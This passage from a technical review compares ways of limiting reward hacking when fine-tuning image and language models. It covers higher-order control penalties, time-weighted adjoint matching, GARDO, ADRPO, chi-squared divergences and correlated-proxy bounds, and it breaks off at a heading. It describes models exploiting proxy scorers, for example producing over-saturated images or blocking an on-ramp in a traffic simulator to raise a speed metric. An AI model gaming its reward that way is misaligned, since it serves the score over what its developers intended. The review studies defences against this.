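At a scale of 10¹¹, order 4 scored lower than the quadratic. Changing the scale moved order 4's HPSv2 score by 0.019, more than the largest difference between orders in the main comparison. The higher orders therefore benefited from a search over scales, while the quadratic results list only one scale.

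Which penalty was stricter depends on the length of the adjoint, ‖a‖, as well as on the scales. With the best scales, the optimal control is 10⁵ · ‖a‖ for order 2 and 1,000 · ‖a‖^(1/5) for order 6. The two are equal when ‖a‖ is about 0.003. Order 6 allows the larger control for shorter adjoints, and order 2 does for longer ones.

At order 6, the scale had little effect on HPSv2, which stayed between 0.327 and 0.329 even though the target control for a given adjoint grew 40-fold across the range of scales. If training had reached these targets, the scores would probably have differed more.

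A likely explanation is that training ended before the models reached their targets. Guo and colleagues capped the length of the gradient and used Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. Under these settings, a network does not move proportionally faster towards a more distant target. The number of updates may therefore have limited how much the models changed more than the penalty did, much as early stopping would.

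### Reward and coverage on FLUX

Guo and colleagues trained FLUX for 500 updates on prompts from the dataset behind HPSv2. Here they measured how much of the base model's output survived, using coverage and recall:

| Method | Trained steps | HPSv2 | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.290 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 0.458 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| ReFL-5 | – | 0.466 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
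| Order 2 | 1 | 0.413 | 0.376 | 0.129 |
| Order 4 | 1 | 0.449 | 0.204 | 0.037 |
| Order 6 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.139 | 0.012 |
| Order 2 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.306 | 0.057 |
| Order 4 | 3 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.042 |
| Order 6 | 3 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.083 |
| Order 2 | 20 (all) | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.106 |

With one trained step, each increase in order raised the reward and lowered the coverage. Lowering the penalty coefficient should do the same, so these three rows cannot show whether the penalty's shape or its strength caused the change. They also cannot show whether spreading the control over time helps, because the loss includes only one moment. At that moment, a higher order can change only the control's overall strength and how it varies between images.

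The best evidence for a higher order comes from comparing two runs that reached the same reward. With three trained steps, orders 2 and 6 both reached a reward of 0.422, but order 6 had higher coverage (0.396 against 0.306) and recall (0.083 against 0.057). The held-out scorers rated the two runs about equally, with ImageReward at 1.505 for order 2 and 1.502 for order 6.

Other measures weaken that result. Outputs for the same prompt varied slightly more under the quadratic, with LPIPS at 0.454 against 0.450 and 1 − MS-SSIM at 0.843 against 0.813. Diversity measures often disagree. In *RefMix* (2026), a method for preserving diversity raised three of them for one training objective but slightly lowered a fourth.

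The quadratic run with one trained step also came close to order 6 with three steps. It had a slightly lower score (0.413) and slightly lower coverage (0.376), but much higher recall (0.129). Guo and colleagues give no margin of error for coverage or recall, so it is unclear how many of these differences would recur in a second run.

Raising the order from 4 to 6 also had opposite effects depending on the truncation, increasing the reward with one trained step but lowering it from 0.449 to 0.422 with three. A difference in reward scale could explain this. The published settings list a single scale for FLUX, 2 × 10⁵, and a single one for SiT, but the higher orders on SiT used much larger values. Ping and colleagues isolated the effect of penalty strength on a larger related model, FLUX.2-Klein-base-9B, by varying only the KL coefficient.

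### Penalised and unpenalised training

The advantage over training without a penalty is larger. Order 6 with one trained step scored slightly higher than ReFL-5 (0.470 against 0.466) and had about three times the coverage (0.139 against 0.047). Order 4 with three steps scored 0.009 lower than DRaFT-1 but had nearly three times the coverage (0.224 against 0.080).

However, the tables compare every method after 500 updates. *RefMix* tracks reward and diversity throughout training and shows diversity falling as reward rises. An earlier ReFL checkpoint, with a reward near 0.42, might therefore have kept much more coverage than the final one. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026), ReFL raised the HPSv2.1 score of FLUX.2-Klein-base-9B from 0.287 to 0.427 in 300 updates. Guo and colleagues used a different model and scorer, but the result suggests that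 ReFL can reach a reward near 0.42 well before 500 updates.

The methods differ in more than the penalty, since only adjoint matching trains the network towards a target velocity. Running the same algorithm with an extremely weak penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

Even the best penalised run lost most of the base model's coverage. If a base image's neighbours all come from the same prompt, its circle reaches as far as the most distant of the other five base images. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the image would go uncovered only if all six new images were farther from it than all five old ones. By symmetry, the chance of that is 1 in 462, because there are 462 equally likely sets of five nearest images among the eleven. The expected coverage would therefore be about 0.998, compared with 0.396 for the best run.

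### Training time

Truncation accounts for nearly all of the time saved. Cutting a FLUX update from 345 seconds to 32 shortens a run of 500 updates on seven GPUs from about 48 hours to 4.5. With three trained steps, an update takes 65 seconds and a run about 9 hours. DRaFT-1 and ReFL-5 were faster than both, at about 25 and 24 seconds per update. The order of the penalty had almost no effect on speed.

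The full-length run was also worse on most measures. With a quadratic penalty, training on all 20 steps gave a lower reward than training on one (0.382 against 0.413) and lower coverage (0.262 against 0.376). Guo and colleagues found that training on more steps made optimisation slower and less likely to converge. The full-length run may therefore have needed more updates, so its result is weak evidence of how a full-length penalty would perform with enough training.

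### Reward hacking was not the main thing measured

All three held-out scorers rated every fine-tuned FLUX model above the base model, including those trained without a penalty, so by these measures there was no reward hacking to prevent. ImageReward rose from 1.074 to 1.556 with DRaFT-1 and to 1.473 with ReFL-5. It was between 1.470 and 1.557 for the penalised runs with one or three trained steps. PickScore rose from 0.221 to between 0.234 and 0.236 for all of these models.

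Guo and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking partly on example images. They describe the outputs of DRaFT and ReFL as often overly bright or flashy, with a worse match to the prompt. This is plausible, since Hong and colleagues also found that an HPS reward led to over-saturated colours. But DRaFT-1's score on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, was almost the same as that of the best penalised run. Guo and colleagues reported CLIPScore figures for SiT but not for FLUX.

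Human judges could settle whether people prefer the penalised outputs. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* includes such a test, with five raters per item and 1,500 judgements for each question in a comparison. The paper compares models, including one trained on HPSv2.1, and also tracks colour saturation and diversity as signs of reward hacking. Individual raters agreed with the majority 76% of the time, so a reliable comparison needs many judgements.

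The experiments also do not show whether a higher power preserves more of the base model than KL does at the same reward. Coverage and recall are available only for FLUX, where every penalised run used the deterministic sampler, and on that sampler even the quadratic penalty is not a KL penalty. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with KL for a different penalty, using baselines that reach the same reward.

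### Later tests

No other team appears to have repeated the comparison of orders. Beyler and Bach discuss the method, but in their experiments they keep the cost quadratic and vary its weight over time. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) develops a theory of general control costs and proposes an algorithm but does not test it.

Their theorem guarantees a unique optimal control, but it doesn't cover the penalties that Guo and colleagues used. It requires noise at every step and a strongly convex cost, meaning it must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The fourth and sixth powers are almost flat near zero, so they aren't strongly convex. Adding a small quadratic term would make the cost strongly convex, but it wouldn't add the missing noise.

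*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) compares 10 and 40 sampling steps in standard adjoint matching. Using 40 steps took 182 seconds per update instead of 73 but did not consistently improve the trade-off between reward and quality. This is evidence that adjoint matching can use fewer steps, although the 10-step version takes larger steps over the whole path, which is different from training on only the last few steps.

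The same paper casts some doubt on the idea that removing the noise speeds up training. To reach the same reward, the deterministic method of Liu, Xiao and colleagues needed about 2.9 times as much computation as adjoint matching for PickScore and 1.2 times as much for HPSv2.1. Their method relies on a second network, so the result may not carry over to deterministic adjoint matching.

*NormGuard* (2026) tests a related penalty, which applies to growth in the length of a flow model's velocity vectors. It reports that RL fine-tuning lengthens these vectors, which adds excess brightness and colour to the images. The penalty improved perceptual quality across several models, training methods and rewards. Penalties of any order on the control norm do not distinguish this growth from a change of direction. If a velocity has length 10, stretching it to 12 gives a control of length 2, and so does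 turning it by about 11.5 degrees without changing its length. A penalty on velocity growth applies only to the stretch.

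## Varying the penalty over time and between samples

Raising the power of the control norm changes how fast the penalty grows with the size of an update. Developers can also keep a quadratic or KL penalty and vary its coefficient, so that the penalty is stricter at some generation steps or for some images. This helps only if they know which steps determine the features worth preserving, or which images have misleading scores.

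### Coarse features settle first

Image models determine the outline of a picture before its details. Beyler and Bach explain this through spatial frequencies. In natural images, slow variations across the picture, such as an animal's shape, are much stronger than fast ones, such as its fur, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Adding noise therefore hides the details first, and generation, which reverses the process, recovers them last. After a certain point in generation, nearly every continuation of a given noisy image has the same outline.

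*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how different sampling steps affect diversity by generating images that shared some of their steps and comparing them using DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human judgements. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps, where the sampling noise is strongest.

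### A weight on the control

Weighted adjoint matching, which Beyler and Bach published in October 2026, counteracts this by multiplying the squared control by a weight w(t) that is high early and low late. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · ½ E ∫ w(t) · ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt,

where u is the control already divided by the noise level σ. Setting w = 1 throughout gives back the ordinary KL penalty. Han and colleagues had earlier allowed a separate KL coefficient for each sampling step in their theory.

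The weighted penalty is still a sum of KL divergences. By Girsanov's theorem, half the squared control added up from time 0 to time t is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base paths over that stretch. Suppose w is 1 + w₀ before some switching time t_s and 1 afterwards. The penalty is then

β · [ KL(whole path) + w₀ · KL(path up to t_s) ],

so training pays twice for early changes. A weight that falls smoothly is equivalent to many small steps of this kind, and the penalty becomes

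β · [ w(1) · KL(whole path) + ∫ (−w′(t)) · KL(path up to t) dt ],

which includes a KL term for every initial stretch of the path.

The algorithm changes in one place. In the regression target of adjoint matching, the weighted version divides the correction from the lean adjoint a by w(t):

v_base − (σ²/2) · a / w(t).

The weight leaves the adjoint calculation and the sampling unchanged, so it adds no computation. Beyler and Bach prove that the expected loss has zero gradient only at the optimal control, although training a network with limited capacity may stop at a different control.

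Truncation leaves the early steps out of the loss, so the network's velocity at those steps can drift from the base velocity. A very large early weight keeps those steps in the loss with a target almost equal to the base velocity, which pulls the network back towards it.

### What the optimum looks like

For the step-shaped weight, solving the late part of the problem first gives an explicit optimum. Let Z(x) be the base model's average of exp(reward/β) over the finished images that can follow from a noisy image x at time t_s. Under the memoryless schedule, the optimal distribution of noisy images at t_s is proportional to

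q(x) · Z(x)^(1/(1 + w₀)),

and from each noisy image onwards the model follows the usual exponential tilt.

In the earlier example, the base model draws cats and dogs equally often, the proxy scores dogs higher by 1, and β = 1. If the choice of animal is settled by t_s, an unweighted penalty raises the share of dogs to 73%. With w₀ = 9 the share is 52.5%, and it approaches 50% as w₀ grows. In that limit, fine-tuning can choose among the images reachable from each noisy image but cannot make promising noisy images more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treated the same restriction as a bias when it arose from the starting noise. Weighted adjoint matching imposes it at a later time to keep the balance between kinds of output.

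An exploit that appears only in the details gets no extra penalty. For example, a model can add a misleading texture to every cat and dog after t_s, when the ordinary tilt applies.

### Tests on clusters and digits

Beyler and Bach first tested the method on their two clusters of points. Plain adjoint matching followed the trade-off between reward and balance that the exponential tilt predicts, except that at high rewards its outputs were less balanced than predicted. With an early weight of 100,000, the reward rose without changing the balance when t_s was 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8. At t_s = 0.25 the result was close to plain adjoint matching, because the two clusters had not separated by then.

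A second experiment used four clusters at the corners of a rectangle, eight units wide and four high, with a reward for moving up and to the right. Plain adjoint matching soon put nearly all points in the top-right cluster. With t_s = 0.6, the left and right halves kept their shares of the points, but within each half the points collapsed into the upper cluster. With t_s = 0.7 or 0.8, all four clusters remained and the points only shifted within them. Generation settles whether a point falls on the left or right, the wider gap, before it settles whether the point falls in the upper or lower cluster, so t_s determines which of these splits the penalty preserves.

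In the MNIST test, where brighter digits earn a higher reward, Beyler and Bach ran a classifier on 50,000 samples from each fine-tuned model. The last column below shows the share of the rarest digit divided by the share of the most common digit.

| Method | 1/β | Average brightness | Zeros | Ones | Eights | Rarest / commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.140 | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 0.83 |
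| Plain adjoint matching | 10 | 0.176 | 18.0% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 0.19 |
| Weighted, t_s = 0.25 | 37 | 0.181 | 12.0% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.20 |
| Weighted, t_s = 0.35 | 92 | 0.180 | 10.6% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 0.54 |
| Weighted, t_s = 0.45 | 227 | 0.180 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 0.64 |

The weighted method with t_s = 0.45 produced slightly brighter digits than the plain method and kept their shares much closer to the original. Rewarding darkness instead shifted the shares the other way under plain adjoint matching, where ones rose to 19.6%, but ones stayed at 10.3% under the weighted method.

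The gain depends heavily on the switching time. With t_s = 0.25, ones were as rare as without any weighting, and eights became more common than under the plain method. Beyler and Bach could find a good value because they could count the samples in each of MNIST's ten labelled classes. A developer fine-tuning a general image model has no comparable list of the features that matter.

The extra balance requires a weaker penalty on late changes, as the second column shows. The model has to change details more to reach the same brightness without changing the digits, so β at t_s = 0.45 is about 23 times smaller than in the plain run. The weaker penalty is harmless when the reward is simply brightness, but it would give the model more room to exploit a learned scorer's errors in fine texture. The experiments measure class balance and reward, so they do not test this.

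The experiments are also small. The digit model has 9 million parameters and takes no prompt, and Beyler and Bach leave prompted models and large image datasets to future work. Their method assumes that coarse features carry most of the meaning and that changing details alone can raise the reward. A reward for the right number of objects in the right positions breaks the second assumption, because number and position are coarse features. The developer can reverse the weight to protect details instead, but must choose between the two in advance.

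Liu, Huang and colleagues provide the closest evidence from large models. They replaced the KL penalty in GRPO with a Wasserstein penalty that is strong in early steps and absent in late ones, and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on PickScore and HPSv3. Diversity was 13% to 18% higher than with existing methods at matched quality. They also gave a bonus to images unlike the others from the same prompt, so the schedule accounts for only part of the gain.

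### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO, which He and colleagues published in December 2025, varies the penalty between images. When the proxy ranks two images correctly, the exponential tilt shifts probability towards the better one. He and colleagues conclude that only images with spuriously high scores need a penalty, and that penalising the rest just slows training.

To find those images, they compare the proxy with two scorers that training does not optimise, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each scorer they compute an image's win rate, the share of the batch that it outscores. The uncertainty of an image is

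U = win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the other two.

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, has U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U, which is two or three of the 24 images generated for each prompt. Because U uses win rates, the three scores don't need to be on a common scale.

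It also makes the measure purely relative. Whenever one image wins a comparison, another loses it, so without ties U averages zero over a batch, however bad the images are. The gate can therefore pick out the most suspicious images in a batch but cannot detect that the whole batch has deteriorated. He and colleagues adjust the penalised share, raising it by a tenth when the batch's average U exceeds its maximum over the last 20 rounds and lowering it when the average falls below the minimum. But under their formula, that average can change only when scores tie.

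### A moving reference model

GARDO also replaces the penalty's reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or 100 training steps have passed since the last replacement.

These are the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested on language models, applied more often. They make the penalty more like a trust region. Since nothing pulls the model back to where it started, any lasting protection against reward hacking must come from slowing or redirecting the updates.

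### Results with GARDO

The main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, text accuracy for 600 steps and GenEval for 2,000. GenEval checks the number, colour and position of objects. The aesthetic score and ImageReward helped to select the penalised images, so HPSv3 and PickScore are the more independent measures of quality:

| Reward and method | Proxy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
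|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, text accuracy | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
| KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Gate and resets only | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| Base model, GenEval | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| KL on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
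| Gate and resets only | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The runs without GARDO in this table omit a step of standard GRPO that divides each group's scores by their spread. He and colleagues found that this step magnifies meaningless differences when the scores are nearly equal, and that omitting it slightly reduces reward hacking.

GARDO matched the proxy reward of unpenalised training and lost much less quality. The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality even better but reached a lower proxy reward in the same number of steps, so these rows do not compare the two methods at the same reward. In the earlier text-accuracy runs on the same base model, a well-tuned KL penalty reached 0.92 without losing image quality when trained for longer, which suggests that GARDO's main advantage is speed.

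GARDO compares more favourably when used with DiffusionNFT, an RL method that trains the velocity field directly. After 400 steps on GenEval, GARDO scored 0.95, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. The version with an ordinary KL penalty needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, and its HPSv3 was then 10.04. Both lost about a third of the base model's diversity.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the gate, because the "gate and resets only" rows combine two changes, and a moving reference might speed up training by itself. With both rewards, those runs also finished below the base model on HPSv3. Adding the diversity term, which multiplies the training signal for each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group, recovered part or all of that drop. Some of the damage returned with longer training. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from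 21.60 to 21.03, while text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

A counting test supports the case against a fixed anchor. He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model drew correctly 1% of the time. After training, accuracy was 9% with a KL coefficient of 0.04, 27% with 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

### Can other scorers expose an exploit?

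GARDO relies on the auxiliary scorers giving low scores to samples that the proxy overrates. This is plausible for text accuracy, since a blurred picture with legible letters scores badly on both auxiliary scorers. But a plain sign with perfect lettering may also score high on text and low on beauty, and the gate would penalise it even though its reward is correct.

The opposite mistake, missing an exploit that all the scorers rate highly, matters more. Hong and colleagues tested GARDO's two auxiliary scorers, among others, on pairs of clean and distorted images. The aesthetic score did worse than chance at picking the clean image, and ImageReward did only moderately better than chance. Of the other scorers, DeQA scored the clean image higher in 51% of pairs, and an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of 202. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, its aesthetic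 scores rose along with the reward, so an aesthetic scorer would not flag the over-saturated colours.

Using HPS and the object detector together as rewards gave more balanced improvements, but the images still had saturated colours and distorted objects. A scorer built for the specific fault did help. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine a prompt that asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The scorer rated the clean image higher in 80% of pairs, although that figure may be optimistic because the dataset is so small. Adding it to the HPS reward raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.45 to 0.58, with some loss of aesthetic quality. The scorer could also serve in a gate. Building such a scorer requires someone to notice the fault first and label examples of it.

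### Letting the reward set the coefficient

ADRPO needs no second scorer. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set the penalty coefficient for each sample to

β₀ − A,

where A is the sample's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Better samples get a weaker penalty. For images they use β₀ = 1 and clip A to between −1 and 1, so the coefficient runs from 0 for the best samples to 2 for the worst.

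The language-model experiments use β₀ = 0.04 and clip the advantage A at ±0.04. GRPO usually divides advantages by their standard deviation within the group. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about 97% of them fall outside the clipping range, so nearly all above-average replies get no KL penalty and nearly all the others get a doubled penalty of 0.08.

In the image version the rule has a second effect, which may explain much of its success. The training loss for one sample is

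A · ‖v − v_sample‖² + (β₀ − A) · ‖v − v_base‖²,

where v_sample is the velocity that leads straight to the generated image. The first term attracts the model to good samples and repels it from bad ones. With a fixed coefficient β, the two squared terms have a total weight of A + β, which turns negative for a bad enough sample, and the loss can then fall forever as the model moves away. Under ADRPO the A's cancel and the total weight is always β₀. The loss has a minimum at

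v = v_base + (A/β₀) · (v_sample − v_base),

so the rule keeps training stable whether or not the reward is reliable.

Fan, Wei and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIPScore. The fixed-penalty method in the table weights samples by reward and penalises the squared change in velocity:

| Method | CLIPScore (the proxy) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
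| Base model | 29.27 | 0.97 | 5.53 | 5.08 |
| Fixed penalty | 31.42 | 1.22 | 5.29 | 3.86 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 1.61 | 6.27 | 5.13 |

ADRPO did better than the fixed-penalty method on every measure and kept the base model's diversity, within a standard error of about 0.5. However, the fixed-penalty method never pushes the model away from bad samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the penalty coefficient.

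The comparisons with GRPO are cleaner because both methods use the same RL algorithm. On Qwen3-0.6B, ADRPO reached about five times GRPO's reward, but this was the proxy reward used in training. On an audio-reasoning test with checkable answers, ADRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 68.6% to 76.0%, while GRPO raised it to 74.2%. Halving or doubling the clipping range changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With the doubled range, the coefficient is negative for the best answers, so training rewards divergence from the base model on those answers.

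The rule relaxes the penalty on high-scoring samples, which is the wrong place for a defence against reward hacking because successful exploits score highly. In the earlier three-outcome example, the base model's average proxy reward is 0.104. With β₀ = 1, ordinary outputs would have a penalty coefficient of 1.10 and good ones 0.10, while exploits, which the proxy scores at 5, would have no penalty. GARDO would single out the same exploits for a penalty, provided its auxiliary scorers ranked them low. ADRPO's image results do not settle whether its rule prevents reward hacking, because the held-out scores rose with the proxy, which suggests that the highest-scoring samples in that experiment were not exploits.

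## Chi-squared and other divergences

Replacing KL with a different divergence is another way to penalise exploits more heavily. The penalty can rise steeply for any output that has become much more common than in the base model, without the extra scorers that GARDO needs.

### A family of divergences

KL and chi-squared both belong to a family called f-divergences. Let w(x) = p(x)/q(x) be the factor by which fine-tuning has made output x more common. An f-divergence is

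D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) · f(w(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w·log w gives the usual KL divergence, and f(w) = −log w gives forward KL, the version that averages over the base model's outputs. Choosing f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which simplifies to

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · w(x) − 1.

KL is therefore the average of log w over the fine-tuned model's outputs, and chi-squared is the average of w over the same outputs, minus one. When fine-tuning changes the model little, KL is close to half of chi-squared, so the coefficient β in a penalty of β · ½χ² is roughly comparable to the β in a KL penalty.

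For the earlier shift from 50% to 90% photographs, half of chi-squared is 0.32, close to the KL of 0.37. The two differ much more for rare outputs. Raising a one-in-a-billion output to 1% adds 0.151 nats of KL but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. If the output had started a thousand times rarer, chi-squared would reach 100 million. Forward KL is 0.010 for the same increase to 1%, and would stay there however rare the output had been.

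### From exponential to linear reweighting

The optimum under any of these penalties comes from the same calculation. Maximise

Σ p(x)·r(x) − β · Σ q(x)·f(p(x)/q(x))

over all p whose probabilities add up to one, and let λ be the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives r(x) − λ = β·f′(w(x)), so

p(x) = q(x) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(x) − λ)/β ).

Tang's conditions for this formula are that the base model gives every output some probability, f′ is strictly increasing and undefined at zero, and some λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Chi-squared fails the condition at zero because its f′ is finite there. Its optimum can give an output zero probability, so the formula needs a floor at zero.

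| Penalty | f(w) | Optimal w |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log w | β/(λ − r) |
| KL | w·log w | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Half chi-squared | ½(w − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative |

Each extra β of reward multiplies an output's weight relative to the base model by e under a KL penalty, but only adds one to that weight under a chi-squared penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.06, an output can become up to 17 million times more common under KL and about 18 times more common under chi-squared. A one-in-a-billion exploit therefore remains extremely rare under chi-squared. A correct answer that the base model almost never finds also remains rare, so chi-squared is a poor choice when training is supposed to teach something new.

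In all three cases, w depends on an output only through its reward, so outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. None of these penalties accounts for how similar two outputs are, either. In Beyler and Bach's two-cluster example, a chi-squared penalty would also shift points towards the narrow cluster, because its average reward is higher.

### The three-outcome example again

While no weight has reached zero, λ under the half chi-squared penalty is just the base model's average reward. The three-outcome example then becomes easy to recompute. The table compares the two penalties at equal average proxy reward, so each row uses a different β for each penalty:

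| Average proxy reward | Exploits, KL | True reward, KL | Exploits, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | 0.5% | 0.107 | 0.3% | 0.125 |
| 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.095 | 0.6% | 0.153 |
| 0.767 | 11.3% | −0.359 | 3.0% | 0.470 |
| 4.686 | 93.1% | −4.624 | 92.2% | −4.529 |

KL does about as well as it can in the first row. Chi-squared keeps improving well beyond that point and reaches a true reward of 0.71 at β = 0.104, where ordinary outputs disappear. If β falls further, exploits start to replace good outputs, and by the last row the two penalties have failed almost equally. Forward KL does worse than either. At a proxy reward of 0.158, its true reward is 0.076, below the base model's 0.094.

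Chi-squared does well here for a specific reason. While every weight is positive, linear reweighting gives

average true reward = base average + Cov(proxy, true)/β,

where the covariance is taken over the base model's outputs. A positive covariance therefore guarantees an improvement. Here it is 0.064, because good outputs are 99 times as common as exploits. If exploits made up more than about 0.36% of the base model's outputs instead of 0.1%, the covariance would be negative, and any use of the proxy under this penalty would lower the true reward.

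Kwa and colleagues showed that a model can raise a heavy-tailed reward without limit while its KL from the base model goes to zero. Limiting the chi-squared divergence prevents this, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average reward can rise by at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. In the earlier example, where rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, a rise of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. This bound gives no protection if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite.

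### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The covariance condition is close to the definition of a reasonable proxy that is central to the theory in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation c with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and for a language model it is the model itself. Like He and colleagues, they define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy.

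One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed parks on the on-ramp and blocks the cars behind it, so highway traffic never has to slow down. The definition of a proxy allows this because it doesn't limit how far the proxy and true reward may differ in situations the base policy never meets. Under an earlier definition of an unhackable proxy, only rescaled copies of the true reward qualified.

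Learned rewards also fit the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

The main theorem is a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/c) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²)·χ²) ].

Both standard deviations are for the base policy, and χ² is the divergence of the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). The part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward is P − cT, which has variance 1 − c². By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving from the base policy to the new one changes the average of P − cT by at most √((1 − c²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

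In the three-outcome example, c is 0.56. At a proxy reward of 0.767, the bound guarantees that the chi-squared optimum gains at least 0.21 in true reward, and it actually gains 0.38. The KL optimum at the same proxy reward has a chi-squared divergence of 12.6, more than three times that of the chi-squared optimum. The bound allows the KL optimum to lose up to 0.58 in true reward, and it actually loses 0.45.

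The theorem shows that a policy with a positive bound has not hacked its reward, but it does not show that such a policy exists. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy would improve both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero and maximising it gains nothing over the base policy. They also construct environments for any such correlation in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. They rely on experiments to argue that realistic tasks often allow some improvement.

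The theorem also excludes any behaviour that the base policy never shows, and it compares the result only with the base policy, not with the best achievable one. A developer must know c to calculate the bound, but c depends on the true reward, which the developer cannot measure during training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the worst-case guarantee weak and derive a stronger one.

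### Occupancy measures

For an agent that acts over many steps, "behaviour" needs a precise meaning. Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E Σ γᵗ · 1[state s and action a at step t].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over this distribution, so the theorem applies directly to occupancy measures.

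The usual KL penalty in language-model training compares the policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state. Small differences in these probabilities can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulator of insulin treatment, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

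Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any f-divergence between action distributions, even after applying any increasing function to it, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward. A simplified version of a construction in their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that under the base policy, an agent in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it spends about half its discounted time in each state. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, the good state's share falls to about 33%, yet the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004 nats per decision. If the proxy favours the bad state, a penalty averaged over decisions does little to prevent this change.

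The two kinds of divergence are equal when a language model gives a single reply to a prompt, because the reply is one action. If each token counts as an action instead, the two KL divergences are still equal up to a scaling factor, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial text. The two kinds can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the outside world's responses also determine which states the agent reaches.

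Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. When the discriminator is optimal, its output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. Training then subtracts a penalty from the reward, which is a multiple of exp(d) for chi-squared and a multiple of d for KL. The method, called ORPO, alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy. Because of the exponential, chi-squared training failed with numerical errors unless Laidlaw and colleagues clipped this term.

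### Results in five environments

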